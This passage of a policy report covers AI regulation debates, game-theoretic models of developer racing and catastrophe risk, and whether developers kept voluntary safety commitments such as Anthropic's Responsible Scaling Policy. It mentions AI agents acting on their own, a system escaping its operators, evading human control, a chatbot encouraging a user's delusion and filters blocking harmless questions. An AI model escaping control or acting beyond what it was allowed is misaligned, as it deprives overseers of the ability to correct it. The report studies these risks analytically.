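Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, draws on the same history to argue that governments should regulate how people use AI rather than how developers build it. Perault works for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. He points out that when someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and doesn't dictate how to make hammers. In the same way, governments let engineers build the internet's basic protocols freely and prosecuted people who used them to commit crimes. He wants governments to enforce existing laws against people who use AI for fraud or discrimination, and to train prosecutors to do so.

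Like liability, punishing users works better for fraud than for a plague, because punishment after a plague comes too late. And when agents act on their own, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, there is no human user to punish. The history cited for this view is also selective, since governments do regulate how companies design aircraft and test drugs. The argument therefore depends on whether a frontier model is more like a hammer or a drug.

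a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* goes further than the hammer comparison suggests. It proposes that a federal office test what AI can do to help with biological or chemical attacks, and whether it can evade human control. Developers of the more powerful models would publish some basic facts, such as who built a model, when they released it and what it is for. None of those facts would tell anyone whether the model was dangerous. a16z and Third Way thus agree that the government should test for dangerous abilities, and the disagreement is over what should happen when it finds one. Third Way would block the release, while a16z asks only for a response based on evidence.

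By May 2026 some of Trump's officials wanted to go further. Claude Mythos and other new models could find and exploit software flaws cheaply, and these officials spoke of regulating AI "like an FDA drug". Londoño complained that an administration that panics at every advance has no policy. But he argues for waiting because nobody yet understands the technology well enough to regulate it. When a model reveals a new danger, people understand the technology better, so an official who had waited for evidence would be expected to change policy at that point.

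### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

Perault argues that startups, unlike large companies, can't assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to comply with complicated rules. a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* adds that conflicting state laws may burden the big platforms but could "cripple" small firms. In its recommendations for the national AI action plan, a16z warns that if small firms can't compete, the United States could lose its lead to China.

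The argument about cost is correct but incomplete. Suppose complying with a law costs $5 million a year. A developer that spends $10 billion a year would hardly notice, but a startup with a $20 million budget would lose a quarter of it. The obvious remedy is an exemption, and Bores's bill exempts companies that spend less than $100 million on training. For a company at that threshold, $5 million would be 5% of its training costs. The exemption doesn't help a startup whose supplier raises prices or withdraws a model because of the law, so small firms could still bear some of the burden, though far less than if the law applied to them directly.

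David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the charge more harshly in October 2025, accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of damaging startups by encouraging state laws, according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). The reply from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, didn't answer the accusation. He called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

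A better answer is that laws on frontier models apply to Anthropic itself. But a rule that costs every company something can still favor one of them. A developer that already runs a test pays nothing extra when the law requires it, while its rivals have to hire staff to run it. A limit on the pace of development could also keep whoever is ahead in the lead. Anthropic could benefit in both ways even if Amodei is sincere. That is a good reason to examine its proposals closely, but a test that would catch a dangerous model is worth requiring no matter who suggested it.

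### Critics who distrust both the companies and their proposals

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) shares Sacks's suspicion of Anthropic but wants more government, not less. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and he believes Amodei is sincere. But he thinks Amodei puts commercial ambition ahead of this concern, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's IPO. In Karpf's view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and the company would revise them if they got in its way.

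Karpf's best example is the plan to give outside evaluators desks inside each company. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so an evaluator earning a fifth of that would soon apply for one. If the industry's own funders matched the salary, the evaluator would depend on them. Karpf expects a relationship like the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts before the company collapsed in 2001.

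The Enron case supports his worry about money better than his point about government force. American law already required Enron to have an outside auditor, but Enron chose and paid the firm. Amodei has answered the complaint that evaluators would be voluntary by including them in his proposed law. The law would also need rules on who appoints and pays them. A public agency could do both, funded by a levy on developers.

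Other critics have similar doubts about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September 2026. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that it lets the companies define their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Cato's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) is more favorable, calling a voluntary commitment between the White House and leading developers "in many ways a positive step".

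Karpf wants regulators to use existing law rather than wait for a new one. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could do much more with its current powers to hold AI companies liable for harm. a16z recommends something close to this, including more money and technical staff for the agencies that enforce existing law. Both could support a larger enforcement budget, though Karpf would use it against developers and a16z mainly against people who misuse the developers' products.

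### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement depends on whether competition makes developers less careful. Bores says that companies are already shortening their safety tests. Amodei accepts that the pressure exists but thinks the race to the top strongly counteracts it. The answer may depend on how much business a developer loses through a short delay. If Company A loses only a few customers by launching three months late, it can complete its six months of testing even if no law requires it.

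People also disagree about whether AI companies keep their promises. The Center for Data Innovation's *Starting with private sector commitments will help the US strike the right balance* (2023) welcomed voluntary commitments because companies and officials can write and refine them much faster than laws. Companies can also weaken them just as fast. Bores says developers have broken theirs, while Amodei points to the revenue Anthropic has given up. If most companies keep their promises even when doing so is expensive, a binding rule would mainly change the behavior of the few that don't.

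The remaining question is whether law can keep up with AI. Amodei compares legislatures to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree, and concludes that they must start now. Londoño also thinks the technology moves too fast for rigid rules, but concludes that legislatures should hold off. Bores's bill avoids part of the problem by setting a duty and letting companies choose the methods, which can change without a new vote. But as training gets cheaper, a developer will be able to build an equally dangerous model for less than the bill's $100 million threshold, and the law won't cover it until the legislature changes the number.

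## How competition between developers can reduce safety

Competition makes many products safer, because customers leave a company whose products hurt them. In AI, competition reduces some harms and worsens others, depending largely on who bears the harm.

### Who bears the harm

Some harm falls on the customer, as when an AI agent deletes a company's files. More competition helps here because it makes it easier for the customer to switch to another developer. It doesn't help when customers don't notice the harm. For example, someone whose delusion a chatbot has encouraged may like the product even more.

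Other harm falls on people who aren't the developer's customers. If a fraudster uses a voice-cloning tool to impersonate a pensioner's grandson, the pensioner can't put pressure on the developer by cancelling a subscription. A developer that adds identity checks has to pay for them and may lose honest users to a rival without them. The market won't correct this harm, and competition can make it worse. The law therefore has to make somebody pay for it, which is difficult when nobody knows where the harm came from. Companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

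A plague or an AI system beyond anyone's control could kill a developer's own staff and customers, so the developer has a reason to be careful that the maker of the voice tool lacks. But the developer's owners would bear only a tiny share of the total loss, while keeping all of the profit from launching early. Being careful also wouldn't protect the developer from a catastrophe caused by a careless rival.

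### When the damage exceeds what a firm can pay

The usual remedy for harm to outsiders is liability, which works as long as the firm can pay. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion wants to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. Further testing would remove the risk and cost $1 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the testing is worthwhile for society. But a court can't take more than the developer has, so the developer's own expected loss is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, and would be the same if the possible damage were ten times larger. By skipping the tests and risking bankruptcy, the developer comes out $900 million ahead on average.

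A richer developer, such as Anthropic with its $1.5 trillion valuation, has more to lose. But most of such a valuation reflects profits that investors expect in the future, and much of it would vanish as soon as a disaster happened. Compulsory insurance would help somewhat, though insurers can also run out of money. An insurer would charge more to cover an untested model, so the developer would face that cost before any harm occurred.

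Even a firm that can pay shouldn't always pay for all the damage, according to Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*. They consider a single developer whose product earns a profit of 1 if it is safe and gives customers a further benefit of C. If it is unsafe, it does total harm D and the developer pays liability L. The developer compares its profit with L, while society compares the whole benefit, 1 + C, with D. The two comparisons give the same answer when

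L = D / (1 + C)

If customers gain three times as much as the developer, the right liability is a quarter of the damage. Under full liability, the developer would pay for all of the harm but receive only a quarter of the benefit, so it would hold back products worth releasing. Reducing the liability makes the developer's limited ability to pay a less severe problem but does not remove it. In the example above, the right liability would be $250 billion, still 25 times what the developer owns.

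Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that liability could deter a developer even though nobody could sue after human extinction, because the developer can't know in advance whether a faulty system would kill everyone or leave survivors who could sue. That seems right, but the deterrent is still limited because a firm can't pay more than its assets are worth.

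### A game with two developers

Competition adds a further problem, which an example with invented numbers illustrates. Two developers are racing to release a new kind of model, and the winner earns 100. Each chooses to be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning, but a fast developer beats a careful one 80% of the time. The risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing is 2% if both are careful, 12% if only one is fast, and 22% if both are fast.

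If both are careful, each can expect half of 100, multiplied by the 98% chance that no disaster happens, which is 49. If only one is fast, it can expect 80 × 0.88 = 70.4, and the careful one 20 × 0.88 = 17.6. If both are fast, each can expect 50 × 0.78 = 39.

| A developer's expected payoff | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| If it is careful | 49 | 17.6 |
| If it is fast | 70.4 | 39 |

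A developer gains 21.4 by choosing speed, whatever its rival does. Both therefore choose speed and get 39 each, when each could have had 49. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out outsiders, who may lose far more than the developers. If outsiders would lose 5,000 in a disaster, the extra 20 percentage points of risk give them an expected loss of 1,000, while the two developers together lose 20.

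A promise doesn't solve the problem, because each developer gains 21.4 by breaking it whether or not the other keeps it. Executives have described a similar problem. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was inclined to support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei said he would also prefer that, but "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

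A developer that is certain to be fined more than 21.4 for being fast does better to be careful, whatever its rival does. If both are careful, neither pays a fine. If the regulator catches only half of all breaches, the fine has to exceed 42.8, which is more than either developer expects to earn when both are fast. If it catches one in five, the fine has to exceed 107, which is more than the whole prize, so the regulator runs into the same limit as the courts. Catching more breaches can therefore do more than raising the fine. A fine for speed also has an advantage over liability for damage, because the regulator can collect it before a disaster, while the developer still has money.

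The race would also end if winning mattered less. If the winner had to give the loser 41% of the prize, a fast developer facing a careful one could expect about 48.8, slightly less than the 49 it would get by being careful too. Both developers would also be careful without any rule if a fast one beat a careful one only 55% of the time. So the result depends heavily on how much business a head start wins, and the 80% in the example is an assumption that it wins a lot.

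### Narrow leads and crowded fields

Formal work on AI races largely goes back to *Racing to the Precipice*, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) describe its model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. Several teams compete to build an AI system powerful enough to transform society. Each team receives a random capability, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. The model also includes "enmity", which is how bad a team considers a rival's victory, from 0 (no worse than its own) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

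When the teams know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead in capability over the runner-up divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the winner chooses a safety of 0.4, and a disaster follows 60% of the time. With a lead of 0.5 and the same enmity, it would choose to be completely safe. A crowded field is more dangerous because the two best teams are usually closer together. If capabilities range from 0 to 0.5 and enmity is 1, the average risk of disaster is 83% with two teams and 92% with five. The direction of this effect matters more than the figures, which are absurdly high as forecasts. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, more surprisingly, that the risk can rise when teams know more about their position in the race. A leader that learns how close its rival is may decide that it can't be careful and still win.

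Bova and colleagues use the model to study a windfall clause, under which developers pledge part of any enormous profits to good causes. In the example with a 60% risk, suppose both teams pledge half of the prize to causes they value as much as winning. This halves their effective enmity to 0.25, so the winner doubles its safety to 0.8 and the risk falls to 20%. Firms gain from joining under a wide range of conditions, especially when the race is most dangerous. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with transformative AI might be powerful enough to thwart any lawsuit over its pledge.

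In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) examine how the number of competing firms affects the risk of disaster. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches or surpasses people at a wide range of mental tasks. In their model, each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, and the risk of disaster rises.

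Beyond a critical number of firms, every firm expects to lose by reaching AGI, but they all race anyway. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

The same critical number of firms determines how extra resources, such as computing power, affect risk. More resources always bring AGI sooner, but below the critical number firms put some of the extra into safety and the risk falls, while above it the risk rises. A government that restricted chips could therefore make a small industry more dangerous. It isn't obvious whether today's handful of frontier developers is below that number, so the result is a better reason to doubt that restricting chips is safe than to give developers more of them.

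### Launching too early, or waiting for someone else

Competition can also make firms too slow to launch, a possibility the models above leave out. Choi and colleagues imagine two firms, each with a new AI product that may be unsafe. A firm can launch now and learn from what happens, or test privately for one period and launch if the test finds nothing wrong. A firm that launches first with a safe product keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives, because its users have supplied it with data and find it inconvenient to switch.

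Here is an example that uses their formulas with invented numbers. The market is worth 1 per period to firms with safe products, and a firm that supplies the whole market with an unsafe product pays 1.2 in liability. The two firms' products are so similar that either both are safe or neither is, and there is a 50% chance that they are safe. A firm that launches alone now therefore loses an average of 0.1 in the first period. It could avoid that loss by waiting, because private testing would show for certain whether its product is safe. But if launching first raises a firm's later market share from 50% to 80%, it gains 0.3 when the products are safe, or 0.15 on average, which outweighs the loss of 0.1. Both firms therefore launch early and earn an average of 0.2 each, though they would have earned an average of 0.25 each by waiting.

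Whether the firms race depends on the size of the first-mover advantage. If launching first secured only 55% of the later market, both firms would wait. At 65%, each would launch early only if it expected the other to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by the "fear of missing out". Similar products make a race more likely, because a head start matters only if the rival's product is also safe. If the risks were unrelated, both products would be safe only a quarter of the time. Even an 80% share would then bring an average gain of 0.075, too little to make a firm launch early if its rival waited.

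When private tests are poor and the products are very similar, one or both firms may instead hold back, because each would like the other to launch first and reveal whether the technology is safe. This can happen even when the two would make more money in total if both launched. Choi and colleagues find that as the probability of an unsafe product rises, the main danger is no longer a race but too little entry. At still higher probabilities, both firms wait, as they would if they were coordinating.

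All of this assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does more harm. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not for an AI system that has escaped its operators. A firm that waits to learn from a rival's launch may not survive if that launch causes a catastrophe. The risk of excessive caution is therefore a good reason to be careful with rules on ordinary products, but a much weaker reason not to delay a model that could cause irreversible damage.

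### When developers slow down without being forced

The two developers in the table choose only once, but real developers release many models and watch each other, so one that breaks a truce this year may face a faster rival from then on. Suppose the developers played the same game every year and one breach ended the truce for good. The developer that broke it would gain 21.4 once and lose 10 in every later year, so three years of retaliation would leave it worse off, if it didn't discount the future too heavily.

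Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study this kind of restraint. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause up to a maximum speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises steadily but more slowly than that maximum. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only if at least one firm is above the threshold, and the risk can then grow as the leading firm gets further ahead. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

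In this model, firms race when the danger is low, because the profits from going faster outweigh it. When the danger is very high, a race can't last, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Fudenberg and Koh use "pacing" to mean slowing to the safety threshold. When the danger is in between, the firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.

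The thresholds for pacing and racing depend on how fast safety advances. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Pacing then becomes possible when the effective rate of disaster reaches 0.5 per unit of time, and racing stops being stable above 1. If safety advances at nine-tenths of top speed, these thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes it easier for rivals to restrain themselves, in addition to fixing particular dangers.

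In the middle range, which is the most interesting for policy, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone if it expects the other to keep racing. A law or a credible agreement could change those expectations, and once each firm expected the other to comply, neither would want to break the rule. This makes enforcement much easier than in the two-developer game, where each developer is always tempted to cheat.

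Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a firm could race in private and build a lead before its rival noticed. At some intermediate levels of danger, pacing continues only if the delay between building a model and revealing it is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside each firm could shorten this delay. That is a better argument for Amodei's plan to place evaluators in companies than the comparison with bank supervisors, because here the evaluators reassure rivals as well as the public.

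In the earlier *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent and that the danger comes only from further development. If each firm can immediately see the other stop, and both know the other is rational, they stop by the point where another step would not be worth the risk even if the rival stood still. They still go at least as far as a monopolist would. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both may race until disaster, and they certainly will if each has little trust that its rival would ever stop. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can do harm because each firm loses little by waiting to see the other stop first.

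This restraint only partly protects the public. The firms in both papers consider their own profits but not everyone else's losses, so they slow down when it benefits them, which may be much later than society would want.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how competition affects the timing of AI development during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its computing power to use to make AI more capable. A slower developer has more time to accumulate safety knowledge, but it is also exposed to dangerous systems for longer. In the main case, slowing down reduces the total danger.

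| Scenario | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three under a common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

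Gan explains the gap by asking how much a month's delay must reduce the accumulated danger before a developer will accept it. Under a common rule, a month's delay only postpones profits by a month, so developers accept it if it lowers the danger by 0.25 points. (A point is about one percentage point of risk when the total is small.) A racing developer requires a reduction of about 8.3 points. Late profits still account for 0.25 of these. Another 0.5 arises because each of the three developers counts only a third of the danger it adds, and the remaining 7.5 comes from the fear of losing the commercial prize to a rival.

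One careful developer can't achieve much alone in this model. If it cuts its capability research to the level the common rule would set, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement the rule would bring if it bound all three. When Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, they partly offset this by putting 75% into capability research, and the risk falls only to 53.6%. For the same reason, he expects the White House Accord, which covers safety controls but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

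The 18-month figure is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 75% chance of catastrophe, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. He also assumed that racing developers spend half of their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of competition to match. The model calculates how much longer the developers would take if they could decide together, given that they take 18 months when they race. It therefore can't show that competition produces an 18-month takeoff.

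That answer depends on some generous simplifications. Developers in the model earn nothing from customers during the takeoff, so they lose no sales by moving very slowly. The common rule also doesn't account for patients who would wait years longer for medicines that better AI might discover. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does. A rule that accounted for all of this might well allow a pace much faster than 69 months.

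The size of the benefit also depends on the starting risk. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the starting risk is below about 11.8%, the model can't reproduce the assumed racing speed at any strength of competition. It also can't fit a takeoff shorter than about 13 months. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, although those surveys don't ask about a takeoff at full speed, which should be more dangerous. The direction of the result is more robust than its size. For example, if takeoff takes 36 months under racing, the common rule extends it to 84 months.

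### Where the models disagree

Researchers disagree most sharply over whether the threat of a worse disaster would make developers more careful. Tan says it would not. In his model, two rivals both suffer the catastrophe no matter which of them causes it, so each expects the same loss whether it deploys or waits, and the size of that loss doesn't affect its choice. A larger catastrophe therefore makes the race worse for everyone without slowing it. Tan also expects smaller disasters to fail as warnings. But Fudenberg and Koh find that sufficient danger makes firms slow down, and Tan himself cites a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation becomes stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first.

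Suppose that in the two-developer game, each developer also loses an extra amount K in a disaster, on top of the lost prize. A developer that chooses speed raises the risk by 10 percentage points, so it gains 21.4 but loses a tenth of K. Once K exceeds 214, both developers are careful. But if the risk were 22% whatever one developer did, K would make no difference to its choice. Tan's conclusion fits a developer that believes a rival will soon deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. Someone who believes that restraint lowers the risk should expect a worse disaster to deter developers. Leading developers may disagree about this, and one that has just watched a rival ignore a warning has more reason to believe the rival will deploy anyway.

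The models also differ on whether one developer's restraint leads others to slow down. In the two-developer game it doesn't, because a developer gains 21.4 by choosing speed against either kind of rival. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals do slow down in response to a credible commitment, which supports the hope of a race to the top. In Gan's main case, rivals slow down only partly, and when the prize is small compared with what every surviving developer keeps, a little restraint by one developer makes the others speed up.

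The models also disagree about whether openness makes a race safer. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that better information about rivals can raise the risk, while Fudenberg and Koh mostly find that it helps. In the older model, each team chooses its level of safety once and can't react afterwards, so learning that a rival is close can only increase the pressure to cut safety. In the newer models, a firm that sees its rival slow down can slow down as well. The effect of openness therefore depends on what developers reveal, since news that a rival has paused may slow a race, while news of its latest breakthrough would speed it up.

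Gan also finds that developers would slow to the pace a common rule would set if they all published their capability findings immediately, since nobody could then get ahead. In the model of Choi and colleagues, however, similar technologies make a race more likely, because the first firm to launch keeps its customers even when its rival has an equally good product. Publication removes a firm's technical lead but not the commercial advantage of launching first, and it also gives the findings to foreign rivals and criminals.

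In nearly all of these models, developers go faster than they would choose to go together when being first is valuable and others bear much of the danger. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models all assume that safety takes time or resources and that speed wins business. Neither assumption has to hold for harms that fall on customers. A bank may refuse to buy an agent that leaks its data, however early the agent comes out, and buy from a safer developer instead. The models apply to dangers that customers can't see or don't bear, and they are a poor guide to the rest of the market.

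### Evidence from the companies

None of these models measures what developers do. Their creators chose most of the numbers to make the mechanism clear or to fit a scenario, and several models needed no numbers. To measure the pressure, researchers would need to know how long each company tests its AI systems, what share of its staff and computing power goes into safety, and how many customers it loses when it delays a release by a month.

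The evidence alongside the models is more indirect. Hassabis and Amodei said they would favor slowing down together, which fits the two-developer game, though executives also have reasons to sound reluctant to race. Tan notes that several safety researchers left leading companies such as OpenAI in 2024, citing concerns that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. They were in a position to know, but people who resign in protest are not a random sample of the staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds only limited evidence on the long-term effectiveness of the safety measures that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted.

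Testing times would be hard to interpret even if every company published them. A test that took six weeks in 2024 might take six days now because AI agents run most of it, and the shorter test could be more thorough. It would be better to compare how the same company tests under more and less competitive pressure. If it regularly drops planned tests in the weeks after a rival's release but completes them when no rival is close, competition is probably the reason.

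## Whether developers keep safety promises under commercial pressure

Outsiders can compare what each company promised with what it did once keeping the promise began to hurt its business, though they can't see how long it tests its models. Frontier developers have made safety promises since 2023, first to governments and then in their own policies. The record is short, and much of it concerns Anthropic, which publishes its promises in detail and logs each change.

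### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models in search of dangers, a practice called red-teaming, and to let outsiders do the same. They also promised to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy. In other commitments, they agreed to share information about risks, label AI-generated images and sound, and report publicly on what each model could do.

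Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how far all 16 companies had complied. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program to detect employees who might steal a model. Two researchers independently answered every question for each company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

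The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon and Meta 67% each, and Apple 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise. The company may still have kept it. The companies had promised public reports under just one of the eight commitments, and publishing details of their security would help thieves. Some high marks are weak evidence too. Several companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated images and sound because they don't make any. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms hides abuse.

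All 16 companies that Wang and colleagues assessed reported what their models could do, which also helps market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed for every danger on the list, and only they had agreed to share non-public information with the government. This fits the idea that companies keep the promises that help them sell. But the researchers had no record of what the companies would have done without the commitments. The companies competing hardest scored highest, perhaps because the commitments matched what the earliest signers were already doing.

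The White House created no way to monitor whether developers kept their commitments. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments in place, with no one required to enforce them.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining which risks it would consider intolerable before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The deadline seems to have helped with publication, since Meta, which had no framework, published one that February and xAI published a draft. The second promise is much harder to check, because each company sets its own limit and judges for itself whether a model has crossed it.

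### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made a similar promise before Seoul. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 dealt with catastrophic risks, which Anthropic (2023) defined as large-scale devastation directly caused by a model, such as thousands of deaths. The policy assigned more capable models to higher "AI Safety Levels", each with its own safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models became too capable for its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government's 2023 summit, describes this promise as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

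The policy had its first serious test in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that its models would not help a novice produce chemical or biological weapons, and moved up to the third safety level. Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the policy and later led its rewriting, describes the work in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an essay that gives his own views, not Anthropic's. Engineers had to build filters that block dangerous answers, run them cheaply on every product and deal with customers whose harmless questions had been blocked. Many of the people involved had other priorities. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have achieved this much protection without something very like the policy. He is an insider, but his account is more believable because he is unsure whether the effort was worth it.

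Anthropic also loosened the policy around the time of that test. The first version required Anthropic to define the tests for the next safety level before it built models at the current one. It dropped this requirement in March 2025, writing that dangerous abilities don't fall into neat levels. In May, the month it moved up to the third level, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that level's security had to stop. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal one anyway. Both reasons are plausible, but each change made a requirement easier just as it was about to matter. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

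Smaller failures had the same result. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted on its policy page that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). The new version of the policy allowed six months, to avoid rushed tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained the central promise not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

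### What changed in February 2026

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ended that promise. It separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

The difference between what Anthropic recommends and what it promises is clearest for AI that speeds up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic recommends that a developer at that point make a strong argument that even a hostile state could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. Anthropic itself promises to run ambitious research projects on security, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for trouble, and publish a risk report that an outside expert reviews. It wrote of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

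Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. As long as it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies when a close rival has weak safeguards.

Anthropic cited a collective-action problem as its reason. It said that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors continued.

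Karnofsky had wanted the change for about a year, mainly to correct flaws in the policy's design. He does not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. People generally understood the next safety level to require security against state-backed thieves, and he saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing, possibly for years, or doing something equally drastic. In his view, the goal was so far out of reach that it no longer created urgency. It also distorted the company's risk assessments, since finding that a model had reached that level could halt everything.

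Karnofsky also describes a "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that a danger is low nor that it is high. Nine months after Anthropic raised its safeguards against weapons, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a large controlled trial. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused alone in the grey zone would appear to be raising a false alarm.

The gray zone is a problem for any rule that depends on proof of danger. But the pressure on risk assessments is as good a reason to have someone other than the developer make them as to remove the consequence attached to them. In Gan's model, a developer that slows down alone still lowers the risk, so the claim that a lone pause achieves nothing is too strong.

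People also dispute what Anthropic had promised. Karnofsky points out that the company could always revise the policy, which warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. But he accepts that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing even if rivals did not, and that the company was responsible for that impression. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* at LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one reader wrote that Anthropic employees had more than a dozen times described the policy as binding. If so, people who were reassured by the promise, and perhaps some who joined the company because of it, relied on a stronger commitment than the policy contained.

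### The threshold arrives

On November 10, 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress, the kind of threshold Karnofsky had worried about. In the filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. A day earlier, it had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

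The old policy had a similar threshold. If Karnofsky is right about the security it required, Anthropic would have had to choose between a very long pause and breaking its promise once it reached that threshold. It might have had some months to decide, since its judgment was about future models. Under the new policy, it only had to carry out its own plan. This case doesn't show whether a developer would keep an expensive promise to stop, because Anthropic withdrew the promise less than nine months before it might have had to keep it.

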